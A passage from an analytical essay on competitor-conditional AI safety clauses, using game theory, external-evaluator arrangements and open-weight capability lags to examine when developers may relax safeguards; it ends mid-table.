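If a rival gives 50 vetted companies a preview of a dangerous model, a yes-or-no trigger has to either ignore the preview or treat it like a public release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead multiplies the harm expected from a model by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher than 1 for open weights. If the preview's factor were 0.1, it would add a tenth of the expected harm of a public release.

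A rival's internal use of a system is harder to classify. OpenAI's clause can cover it, because developing a system is enough. OpenAI's ordinary test of whether safeguards suffice, however, counts only rivals' deployments. OpenAI has good reason to consider systems before their release. In August 2026, it cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra, which it had not yet released, as signs of growing risk. A month later, it called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts.

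But outsiders seldom learn what happens inside a company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties mostly begin at external release, and that governments and the public generally lack basic information about internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the same gap. Rivals can see a release, but the danger may begin earlier. They may be unable to confirm a system's development until it is on sale, and by then its developer may have built the hidden lead that Fudenberg and Koh warn about.

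A third hard case is theft, where hackers steal a carefully guarded model and run it without its filters. The developer didn't release the model, though its security failed. Whether the public is in more danger depends on the thief, since an intelligence service might keep the model to itself while criminals might sell access. If OpenAI loosened its own filters in response, it would be reacting to something its rival didn't choose to do. At most, this could make rivals spend more on security.

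### High risk by whose threshold?

OpenAI judges rivals' models by its own thresholds, though rivals may define theirs differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the companies' definitions for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws useful to attackers. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy instead requires that the model be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". A model can therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyberattack category in February 2026, though it still tests for the capability. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of the Critical threshold that OpenAI says Astra has met.

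Suppose Google released a model that was High by OpenAI's definition but below Google's own threshold, with only light safeguards. Google would have kept all its promises, yet OpenAI could treat the release as a trigger. Google might then see OpenAI's response as the first breach.

OpenAI would also have trouble applying its own definition. Its capability tests are meant to use the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. A rival is unlikely to provide such a version, and tests of the rival's public product may understate what the model can do. This problem is smallest in the most flagrant case, a model that refuses nothing, and larger for a model whose safeguards stop most people but not a skilled attacker.

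### Comparable on paper or under attack?

Suppose two developers both promise filters, monitoring and checks on customers, but expert testers get past one company's filters in an afternoon and need three weeks to get past the other's. Nobody could tell from the published policies that one company's safeguards hold up better under attack. Conversely, a company with no filters may still protect the public well if it admits only customers it has good reason to trust.

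Read literally, OpenAI's wording compares a rival's practice with OpenAI's promises, since the test is whether the rival is "instituting" safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has "committed to". If OpenAI's practice fell short of its promises, a rival that did the same as OpenAI could count as careless.

There is no common scale for such comparisons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that company frameworks differ in their risk tiers, in how often they require tests and in how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Companies also promise different remedies, from pausing development to deleting a model's weights. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good mitigation "may be very different from another's", and would like third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

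For now, each company decides for itself whether a rival's release qualifies, so the decision usually falls to the developer that wants relief from its own commitments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed independent evaluators who would see roughly what its internal risk teams see. They would help rivals judge Anthropic, but Anthropic would need similar evaluators at rival companies to judge them.

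### Three sources of doubt

Everyone may know that a rival gave 50 companies a preview and still disagree about whether it was a release, because the clause's wording is vague. A definition would resolve that disagreement. If the rival runs the model only internally, the definition may be clear while the facts remain private, and only disclosure or inspection would help.

A developer can also understand the wording and know the facts but doubt that its rivals read the clause the same way. OpenAI might be sure that a preview counts but unsure whether Google expects it to count. Clarifying the clause for OpenAI alone would not remove this doubt, because each developer needs to know how the others read it and that the others know its own reading.

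### How small doubts undermine restraint

Small doubts about how others see the situation can do disproportionate damage. Economists study this with global games, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced these games, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through an example whose reasoning also applies to competitor-conditional clauses.

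In the matching game, each developer either relaxes its safeguards from the start or keeps them unless its rival relaxes. Suppose both face the same response lag, λ, but neither knows it exactly, because it depends on how long a developer would take to decide that the trigger had occurred. Each makes its own estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose also that a developer gains 0.06 in reputation by starting with its safeguards in place.

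Matching then yields 2.06 − 4λ more than relaxing if the rival matches, and 0.06 − 2λ more if the rival relaxes. A developer therefore does better to match when λ is below 0.03 and to relax when λ is above 0.515, whatever its rival does. Between those values, its best choice depends on its rival's. If both developers knew λ exactly, joint restraint would be an equilibrium for any λ up to 0.515.

Uncertainty removes much of that range, one step at a time:

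1. Take a developer whose estimate is exactly 0.515. It gains nothing by matching even if it is sure that its rival will match. But there is a 50% chance that the rival's estimate is higher than its own, in which case the rival will relax. So it relaxes.
2. A developer with a slightly lower estimate faces nearly the same risk and relaxes too. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest estimate at which matching could pay falls to about 0.48.
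3. Each developer can work this out about the other. A rival with an estimate above 0.48 will relax, so the reasoning starts again from there, and the limit falls to about 0.46, then 0.44, and so on.
4. The same reasoning works upwards from 0.03. A developer at that estimate has at least a 50% chance of facing a rival that will certainly match, so it matches, and so does a developer with a slightly higher estimate.

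The two processes meet where a 50% chance that the rival matches is just enough to make matching worthwhile. At that point the two advantages cancel out, so 2.12 − 6λ = 0, and λ is about 0.35 when the errors are very small. As the reputational gain also shrinks, λ approaches ⅓, whereas with certainty it would approach ½.

If a period lasts six months, a response that takes ten weeks has a lag of about 0.38 of a period. Two developers could sustain restraint at that lag if they both knew it exactly, but not if their private estimates differed slightly. Vague wording can also lengthen the lag. If a developer that could respond in eight weeks spends another three arguing about whether a preview is a release, its lag rises from 0.31 to 0.42, past the limit.

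A lag of ⅓ is also where joint restraint stops being risk-dominant. Carlsson and van Damme prove that in two-player, two-strategy games, players must follow risk dominance as the errors vanish. Earlier, ⅓ was a sensible target for a developer with no idea what its rival would do. In the global game, even a developer with an excellent estimate of the lag ends up at ⅓. Morris and Shin describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences. However small the errors, each developer has to allow for a rival that would relax whatever the other did, and for a rival that fears it is facing such a developer.

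Company executives don't eliminate strategies in dozens of steps, but Morris and Shin argue that they don't need to. A player who assumes the other is equally likely to take either action, and picks the better reply, will make the same choice.

The result also depends on private estimates mattering more than public information. Morris and Shin explain that public information carries extra weight in such games because each player learns from it what the others are likely to believe. If both developers published the same credible timetable for responding, restraint could again survive at lags up to ½, although joint relaxation would remain possible. The figure of ⅓ comes from a game with two players and two choices. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show that a single outcome still survives with more players and more choices, but which outcome survives may depend on the exact pattern of the errors.

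### Should the trigger be vague on purpose?

A precise definition of a qualifying release lets rivals work out how much they can do without meeting it. If only a public release counts, a careless developer can sell a model without safeguards to thousands of customers and avoid the definition by calling it a preview.

A sharp line is hard to choose, as a recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift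 the number through their choice of training and test format, and a cap could push them towards riskier methods. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A rival could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

Research on incomplete contracts offers another defence of vagueness. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) shows that when courts cannot verify some of the parties' conduct, the parties may do better to leave some verifiable conduct unspecified too. This lets each side respond to conduct that the contract could not cover. A developer can verify that a rival released a model, but not how hard the rival looked for dangers first. If the developer's clause depended only on the release, the rival would have less reason to look hard.

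A vague clause deters rivals only if they expect it to be read broadly, though. At a lag of 0.25, a rival in the matching game holds back only if it sees more than a two-thirds chance of a response. A vague clause would therefore stop an unguarded preview that a sharp one would have allowed if the rival thought there was a 70% chance that the preview would count, but not if it thought the chance was 40%. Vagueness may also weaken deterrence where a sharp clause would have worked, by making rivals less sure that an ordinary public release would bring a response. A broader reading also gives OpenAI more occasions to lower its own safeguards.

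A vague definition also makes outsiders more suspicious of developers that use the clause honestly. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a developer is looking for an excuse to relax, and that a genuine trigger occurs in 20% of years. An honest developer uses the clause only in those years, but a developer looking for an excuse can find an arguable case in 80% of years. When a developer uses the clause, outsiders should therefore raise their estimate that it was looking for an excuse from 30% to 63%. The estimate should stay at 30% if the definition is precise enough to rule out such excuses.

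The same problem arises in treaties that let a state judge its own excuse. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that it could check whether a war or other emergency existed and whether the country was acting in good faith, but it left the country much freedom to decide what was necessary. AI developers have no such panel, so the argument for vagueness is weak in a relaxation clause, because the developer that interprets the trigger also saves money if it finds that the trigger has occurred.

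Developers leave some terms vague more because they don't yet know how to define them than for strategic reasons. Anthropic says it has found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models, and that its threshold for automated research has "proven difficult to operationalize". A precise definition written too early could use the wrong criteria.

### What a standard of proof changes

Relaxation and conditional-restraint clauses react to the same vagueness in opposite ways. Suppose that "rigorously confirm" and "strong evidence" both mean 90% confidence.

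| Confidence that the rival is careful | Relaxation clause | Conditional-restraint clause |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Safeguards stay | Developer must hold back |
| 60% | Safeguards stay | No duty |
| 20% | Safeguards stay | No duty |
| 5% | Developer may relax | No duty |

Vague terms and missing evidence both push confidence towards the middle of this range. A high standard of proof therefore makes a relaxation clause hard to abuse, but it also makes a conditional-restraint clause hard to activate. If the standard were 50%, both clauses would require restraint in the same cases.

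METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to get strong evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic, yet much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", but those developers are the ones who would need it to apply a clause about Anthropic. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so a rival willing to trust an evaluator might not need to see all the evidence itself.

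The developer also decides what counts as strong evidence. A company that wants to avoid a duty under a conditional-restraint clause can judge the evidence insufficient, and outsiders will find that hard to disprove. OpenAI's relaxation clause requires the company to confirm a rival's failure and publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its own safeguards. The rival can then dispute the claim, which gives some protection against misuse even though the developer judges the evidence.

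That protection weakens the threat because, before responding, OpenAI must establish that the developer is a rival, that it has developed or released the system, that the system is high-risk and that its safeguards are not comparable. Even if OpenAI had an independent 90% chance of establishing each point and always responded when it succeeded, it would respond only 66% of the time. That is just short of the two-thirds chance needed to deter a rival at a lag of 0.25.

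## False alarms and chains of retaliation

A developer that insists on proof can still be wrong about a rival, and its own safeguards can fail accidentally. The earlier results for grim trigger and tit-for-tat assumed that each developer saw exactly what the other did and acted exactly as it intended. Without those assumptions, restraint can break down by accident even when both developers want it.

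Such lapses occur. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the lapse lasted 11 months and that Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is about the disclosure, the company had not noticed the lapse earlier.

### How one mistake spreads

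Suppose that A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A's safeguards fail in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Keeps | Both start with restraint |
| 2 | Relaxes | Keeps | A's mistake |
| 3 | Keeps | Relaxes | Each copies the other's last move |
| 4 | Relaxes | Keeps | The same |
| 5 | Keeps | Relaxes | The same |

Because both follow their rule, they keep alternating, and each averages 3 a round instead of 4. Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the developer due to relax its safeguards keeps them by mistake, both return to restraint. If the other developer relaxes by mistake, both are relaxed and stay that way until one errs again.

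Suppose each developer mistakenly does the opposite of what its rule prescribes in 1% of rounds, and let *k* be the long-run share of rounds in which it keeps its safeguards. It keeps them if its rival kept its own in the previous round and it makes no mistake, or if its rival relaxed its own and it does make a mistake. So *k* = 0.99*k* + 0.01(1 − *k*), which gives 0.02*k* = 0.01, or *k* = 0.5. Each developer therefore keeps its safeguards in only half of rounds, and both do in only a quarter. Mistakes in 0.1% of rounds would give the same result, because the error rate cancels out.

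A lower error rate does make restraint last longer. If each developer errs in 1% of rounds, the chance that a developer keeps its safeguards in round *t* is ½ + ½ × 0.98^*t*. If a round lasts three months, that chance is still 89% after three years, compared with 64% if each developer errs in 5% of rounds. Grim trigger does worse because the first mistake ends restraint permanently, which happens after about 50 rounds on average at the 1% error rate.

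If developers sometimes see a relaxation that did not happen but never miss a real one, both eventually relax their safeguards permanently, because nothing leads either to restore them. If they also miss 10% of real relaxations, each keeps its safeguards about 91% of the time, because missing a rival's relaxation can end a chain of retaliation.

### What forgiveness buys and costs

A developer can also overlook lapses on purpose. Suppose that each developer forgives half of the relaxations it sees and still errs 1% of the time. It intends to keep its safeguards in a share *k* + ½(1 − *k*) of rounds, where *k* is the share in which safeguards are actually kept. With mistakes in both directions, *k* = 0.5 + 0.49*k*, so *k* is about 98%. If all the mistakes were false alarms, *k* would be about 99%, because the developers would forgive half of them.

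Forgiving everything would invite exploitation. Nowak and Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, give the most a player can forgive without making exploitation pay:

*g* = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

The first term covers a rival that relaxes once and then returns to restraint. It gains T − R, and with probability 1 − *g* it loses R − S in the next round. The second term covers a rival that always relaxes. It gets T when the other side forgives it and P otherwise, and its average payoff must not exceed R. With T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, both terms are 0.5. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations of evolving populations, tit-for-tat first displaced the players who never cooperated, and this more generous version then replaced tit-for-tat.

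| Share of apparent relaxations forgiven | Rounds in which each keeps its safeguards | Forgiver's payoff against a permanent exploiter | Exploiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 92% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 96% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 98% | 1 | 4 |

The first column of results assumes two developers with the same rule and a 1% error rate. The payoffs are long-run averages per round and exclude mistakes. A small amount of forgiveness brings most of the benefit, while the forgiver's losses to an exploiter rise steadily as forgiveness increases. At 50% forgiveness, an exploiter does as well as a developer that never relaxes, and the forgiver earns half of what it would have earned with strict tit-for-tat.

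The formula also assumes that players weight future rounds as heavily as the present one. With a discount factor of δ, the limit for these payoffs falls to 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 44% at δ = 0.9 and 17% at δ = 0.6. A 17% forgiveness rate would still keep safeguards in place about 95% of the time. Impatience is therefore less of an obstacle than the lower limits suggest, provided the developers start out willing to reciprocate.

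A developer that knows it has slipped can also accept one round of retaliation without answering it. In the table of moves, A would keep its safeguards in round 4, ending the chain. Anthropic could have done this after finding the gap in its filters. This remedy fails after a false alarm, because the accused developer believes it has done nothing wrong and sees its competitor's relaxation of safeguards as unprovoked.

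### Retaliation when nobody cheated

Forgiveness works when a developer can see most of what its rival does. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study a cartel whose members have agreed to restrict output but see only the market price, never each other's conduct. A low price could mean that a member is secretly overproducing or that demand is weak. In their equilibrium, whenever the price falls below a set level, every firm returns to competitive output for a fixed time, then restricts output again.

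No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it. When the price falls, the firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they punish anyway. If they didn't, cheating would become profitable, because the other firms might attribute the resulting fall in price to weak demand.

The same can happen with safeguards. Suppose that two developers see only a quarterly count of incidents in which someone misused an AI model. The count is alarming in 5% of quarters when both keep their safeguards, and in 45% when one has secretly relaxed. After an alarming quarter, both relax for *N* quarters and then return to restraint. Write *f* for the first probability and *h* for the second. With the usual payoffs, this deters secret relaxation if

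1 − δ^*N* ≥ (1 − δ)/[δ(*h* − 2*f*)].

At δ = 0.9, each punishment must last at least four quarters (*N* ≥ 4). Restraint then lasts 20 quarters on average before a four-quarter punishment, so the developers spend a sixth of the time with relaxed safeguards even though neither ever cheats. If false alarms occur in 10% of quarters, each punishment must last six quarters, and the share of time with relaxed safeguards rises to 38%. If they occur in 17% of quarters, no punishment is long enough to deter cheating.

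OpenAI's clause would not permit this kind of response, because a bad quarter would not meet its standard of proof. This standard protects the public from retaliation against a developer that did nothing wrong.

### When each developer sees something different

All the firms in Green and Porter's model see the same price, so they all know when a punishment starts and ends. AI developers mostly form their own impressions of one another, from different contacts and tests. Suppose A and B each have an independent 2% chance of a false alarm about the other. When A's alarm comes, A should think it 98% likely that B has seen nothing unusual. If A then relaxes its safety measures, B cannot tell whether A is retaliating or cheating. B responds, and the chain in the table of moves begins.

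A might foresee this and decide to ignore the alarm, especially if it trusts B. But if B knows that A will ignore any alarm, B can relax its safeguards without A retaliating. A public signal avoids this dilemma because both developers relax their safeguards at once, and neither gains by keeping them when the other does not.

In theory, a developer can avoid this problem by forgiving exactly as much as the limit allows. With these payoffs, its rival then earns the same whether it keeps its safeguards or relaxes them, so the rival's best choice no longer depends on what the developer has privately seen. But an indifferent rival has no positive reason to keep its safeguards, and a small error about its payoffs would lead it to prefer one option over the other.

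OpenAI's duty to publicly acknowledge any adjustment helps more, because the accused rival can then tell whether OpenAI is retaliating or cheating.

### Six developers

Suppose that six developers all keep their safeguards, and each quarterly judgement of a developer has a 2% chance of being a false alarm. If a single body publishes one finding on each developer, the probability of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. If each developer judges its five rivals separately, there are 30 judgements, and the probability is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Over a year, the two probabilities are 38% and 91%.

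These figures assume that the errors are independent, but errors will often be correlated because several companies may read the same misleading article about a rival. If all five rivals of a developer always made the same mistake about it, the 30 judgements would amount to six independent ones and the probability would fall back to 11%, but each mistake would mislead five companies at once.

A single false alarm can start a chain of retaliation. If A wrongly concludes that C has relaxed its safety standard, and relaxes its own in response, the other developers now have a real relaxation to react to. If each of A's five rivals has an independent 50% chance of following, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will.

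Many alarms will be false even with good monitoring, because real relaxations are rare. If a rival relaxes in 2% of quarters and a developer notices 80% of the time, a 2% false-alarm rate means only 45% of alarms are genuine. A relaxation clause can therefore reasonably require strong confirmation. In a conditional-restraint clause, a false alarm removes the duty. If Anthropic had strong evidence that all five of its rivals were careful, and a 2% chance per quarter of mistakenly losing confidence in each, it would have about a 10% chance per quarter of wrongly dropping a duty to delay.

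### What rivals can see

By late 2026 a developer could learn about its rivals' safeguards from system cards (the documents that companies publish with new models), risk reports, outside tests and leaks. Most of this evidence comes from the rivals themselves.

That is true even of some outside tests. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR approved and Anthropic published in the system card.

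Risk reports contain more, but a rival may not be able to rely on their arguments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found its evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had based part of its case on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared. A competitor that had only the report could reasonably have rejected a correct conclusion.

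Leaks don't require the company's consent, but they come without context. If someone had leaked one of the contractor chats that ran without filters, a rival might have concluded that Anthropic had switched the filters off for its customers too. In fact, the lapse was limited to contractors, and the public learned this only because Anthropic reported it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Under an earlier arrangement with much less access, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

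METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows what evaluators can learn with deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

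Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the speed of AI progress lies in the middle of METR's range. Two competent evaluators with full access could therefore honestly disagree about whether a developer had reached it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

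Outside readers can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. A rival trying to judge Anthropic's restraint would have wanted to see the results.

The secrecy also affects what the company tells the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

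OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four research organisations as outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

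NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the level of access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, during which OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, also thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he welcomes the pilot because OpenAI is running it voluntarily.

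### Letting rivals check without telling them how

Anthropic says it withholds some evidence because it would help malicious users, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Faster rivals would make the race tighter, so his argument is about safety as well as commercial interests.

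Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues for disclosure in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra points out that social and legal obstacles keep competitors from sharing detailed information privately, so they learn about each other mainly from public documents. Those documents are rarely detailed enough for another company to copy a safeguard, and their safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that labs have tried sharing information privately and found it very difficult.

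The two aims conflict more for Anthropic's clause than for OpenAI's, because secrecy is a bigger obstacle to applying it. To apply a relaxation clause, OpenAI needs to know whether a rival's safeguards work. An evaluator could report that skilled testers needed three weeks to get past a filter without explaining how they did it. To apply its duty to delay when it leads, Anthropic needs to know how close its rivals are to a highly capable model, and the best evidence of that is the kind Anthropic redacted from METR's report on Anthropic. Wider knowledge of capabilities can also make a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

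An evaluator that publishes its verdict and keeps the evidence confidential would ease the conflict. It would also give all the developers the same finding, the arrangement in which the false-alarm figure is 11% rather than 45%. METR set a precedent with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's current work is less useful for comparing companies, because it will not establish whether the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI are comparable. METR measured the speed of progress at Anthropic, while at OpenAI it will look for misbehaviour in one large training run and test the monitoring of models.

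Rivals would still have to trust the evaluator, and Cotra argues that only published evidence lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR discloses facts that help readers judge it, for instance that one member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company. It also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A company can replace an evaluator whose verdicts it dislikes, so competitors have some reason to discount a favourable verdict.

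Even a trusted evaluator may be barred from reporting the facts that trigger a clause, such as a rival's development of a dangerous unreleased system. Transluce's agreement lets it study at least one unreleased model at OpenAI but forbids it to publish anything about internal-only models. Its unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If every developer set the same terms, rivals could not learn about an unreleased system from evaluators until its developer released it.

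## Developers outside the arrangement and open-weight models

Embedded evaluators can help only with companies that let them in. Some developers may publish no safety clause that depends on competitors, admit no evaluators and ignore their rivals' promises. If one of them releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's clause lets it respond just as it would to Google or Anthropic.

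### A threat with nobody to deter

If C is outside the arrangement and would release the same model whatever A and B did, the relaxation clauses of A and B do nothing except allow them to loosen their safeguards.

In the payoff table, A and B get 4 each from joint restraint and 2 each from joint relaxation. Suppose C attracts customers who dislike restrictions, taking 1 from each developer that keeps its safeguards and nothing from one that relaxes. Joint restraint then gives A and B 3 each, which is still more than the 2 they would get from joint relaxation, so they do better to keep their safeguards despite C. They would gain by relaxing together only if C took more than 2 from each.

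Restraint between them is more fragile than before, though. Relaxing first against a developer that matches still yields 2 + 4λ, but this must now stay below 3, rather than 4, for restraint to hold. The longest response lag that restraint can survive therefore falls from half a period to a quarter.

Treating outsiders' releases as triggers does more damage. If six outsiders each have an independent 10% chance per quarter of a qualifying release, and one such release leads A and B to relax for good, restraint has a 53% chance of surviving each quarter. If A and B otherwise have a discount factor of 0.95, their effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.53, or about 0.5, the minimum for grim trigger to work. Neither has much reason to protect an arrangement that an outsider will probably end within half a year. The naval powers of the 1930s faced the same difficulty after Japan left their treaty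 system.

A developer outside the arrangement can have its own reasons to be careful. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, removed cybersecurity-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, which was higher than its predecessor but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without this precaution.

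Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, this limit also depends on competitors, because it rises whenever a closed model gets better at hacking. Combined with a clause like OpenAI's, it could produce a loop in which closed developers advance the frontier, Moonshot can then release a more capable model, and the closed developers may loosen their safeguards in response.

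### Why open weights are the hardest trigger

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it privately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who allows this gives up monitoring, automatic filters and bans on abusive users, which all require control over access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves some protection in the weights, but a user who has the weights can often undo that training easily.

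An open-weight model can therefore rarely have safeguards comparable to those of a closed one. If it reaches OpenAI's High threshold, it almost automatically meets the trigger's other conditions. Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did, is a partial exception because users can't simply switch it off.

The developer also can't take the model back, because copies stay in circulation. A clause that restored A's safeguards once C withdrew its model would therefore never take effect.

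If open models reach each level of capability some months after closed ones, a clause that counts them will be triggered repeatedly, and every safeguard against misuse will last only as long as the gap. The clause then works as a schedule for ending safeguards rather than the emergency exception it appears to be.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score.

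Governments have run their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, some of them not public. It then evaluated a model from another Chinese company in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cover only hacking ability. The AISI report finds Kimi comparable to an Anthropic model from June.

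| Estimate (2026) | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Best on each day | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
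| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because of method. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Raschka's figure was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, because the gap widens until the next open release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

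The choice of tester matters even more. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months old. CAISI, which had chosen its benchmarks in advance, found that it matched one about eight months old. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the same model was five months behind. A developer that wanted to relax its restraint could pick DeepSeek's figure and claim that its clause had been triggered half a year earlier than CAISI's figure would allow. There is reason to distrust the smaller figures because, according to Epoch AI, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones.

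Measuring the gap in months can also obscure what attackers still cannot do with open-weight models. In a joint test of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. But in 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

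None of the hacking estimates gives the lag for biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities from its results.

### What a gap of L months is worth

AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. How useful the gap is depends on how long defenders need to prepare.

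Let *L* be the number of months until an equivalent open model appears, and *D* the number of months defenders need, both counted from the closed model's release. Without safeguards on the closed model, attackers have *D* months to exploit the weakness. With effective safeguards, they have *D* − *L* months, or none if *L* is at least *D*. The table assumes *L* is five months.

| Defence | Months needed | Exposure without safeguards | Exposure with safeguards |
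|---|---|---|---|
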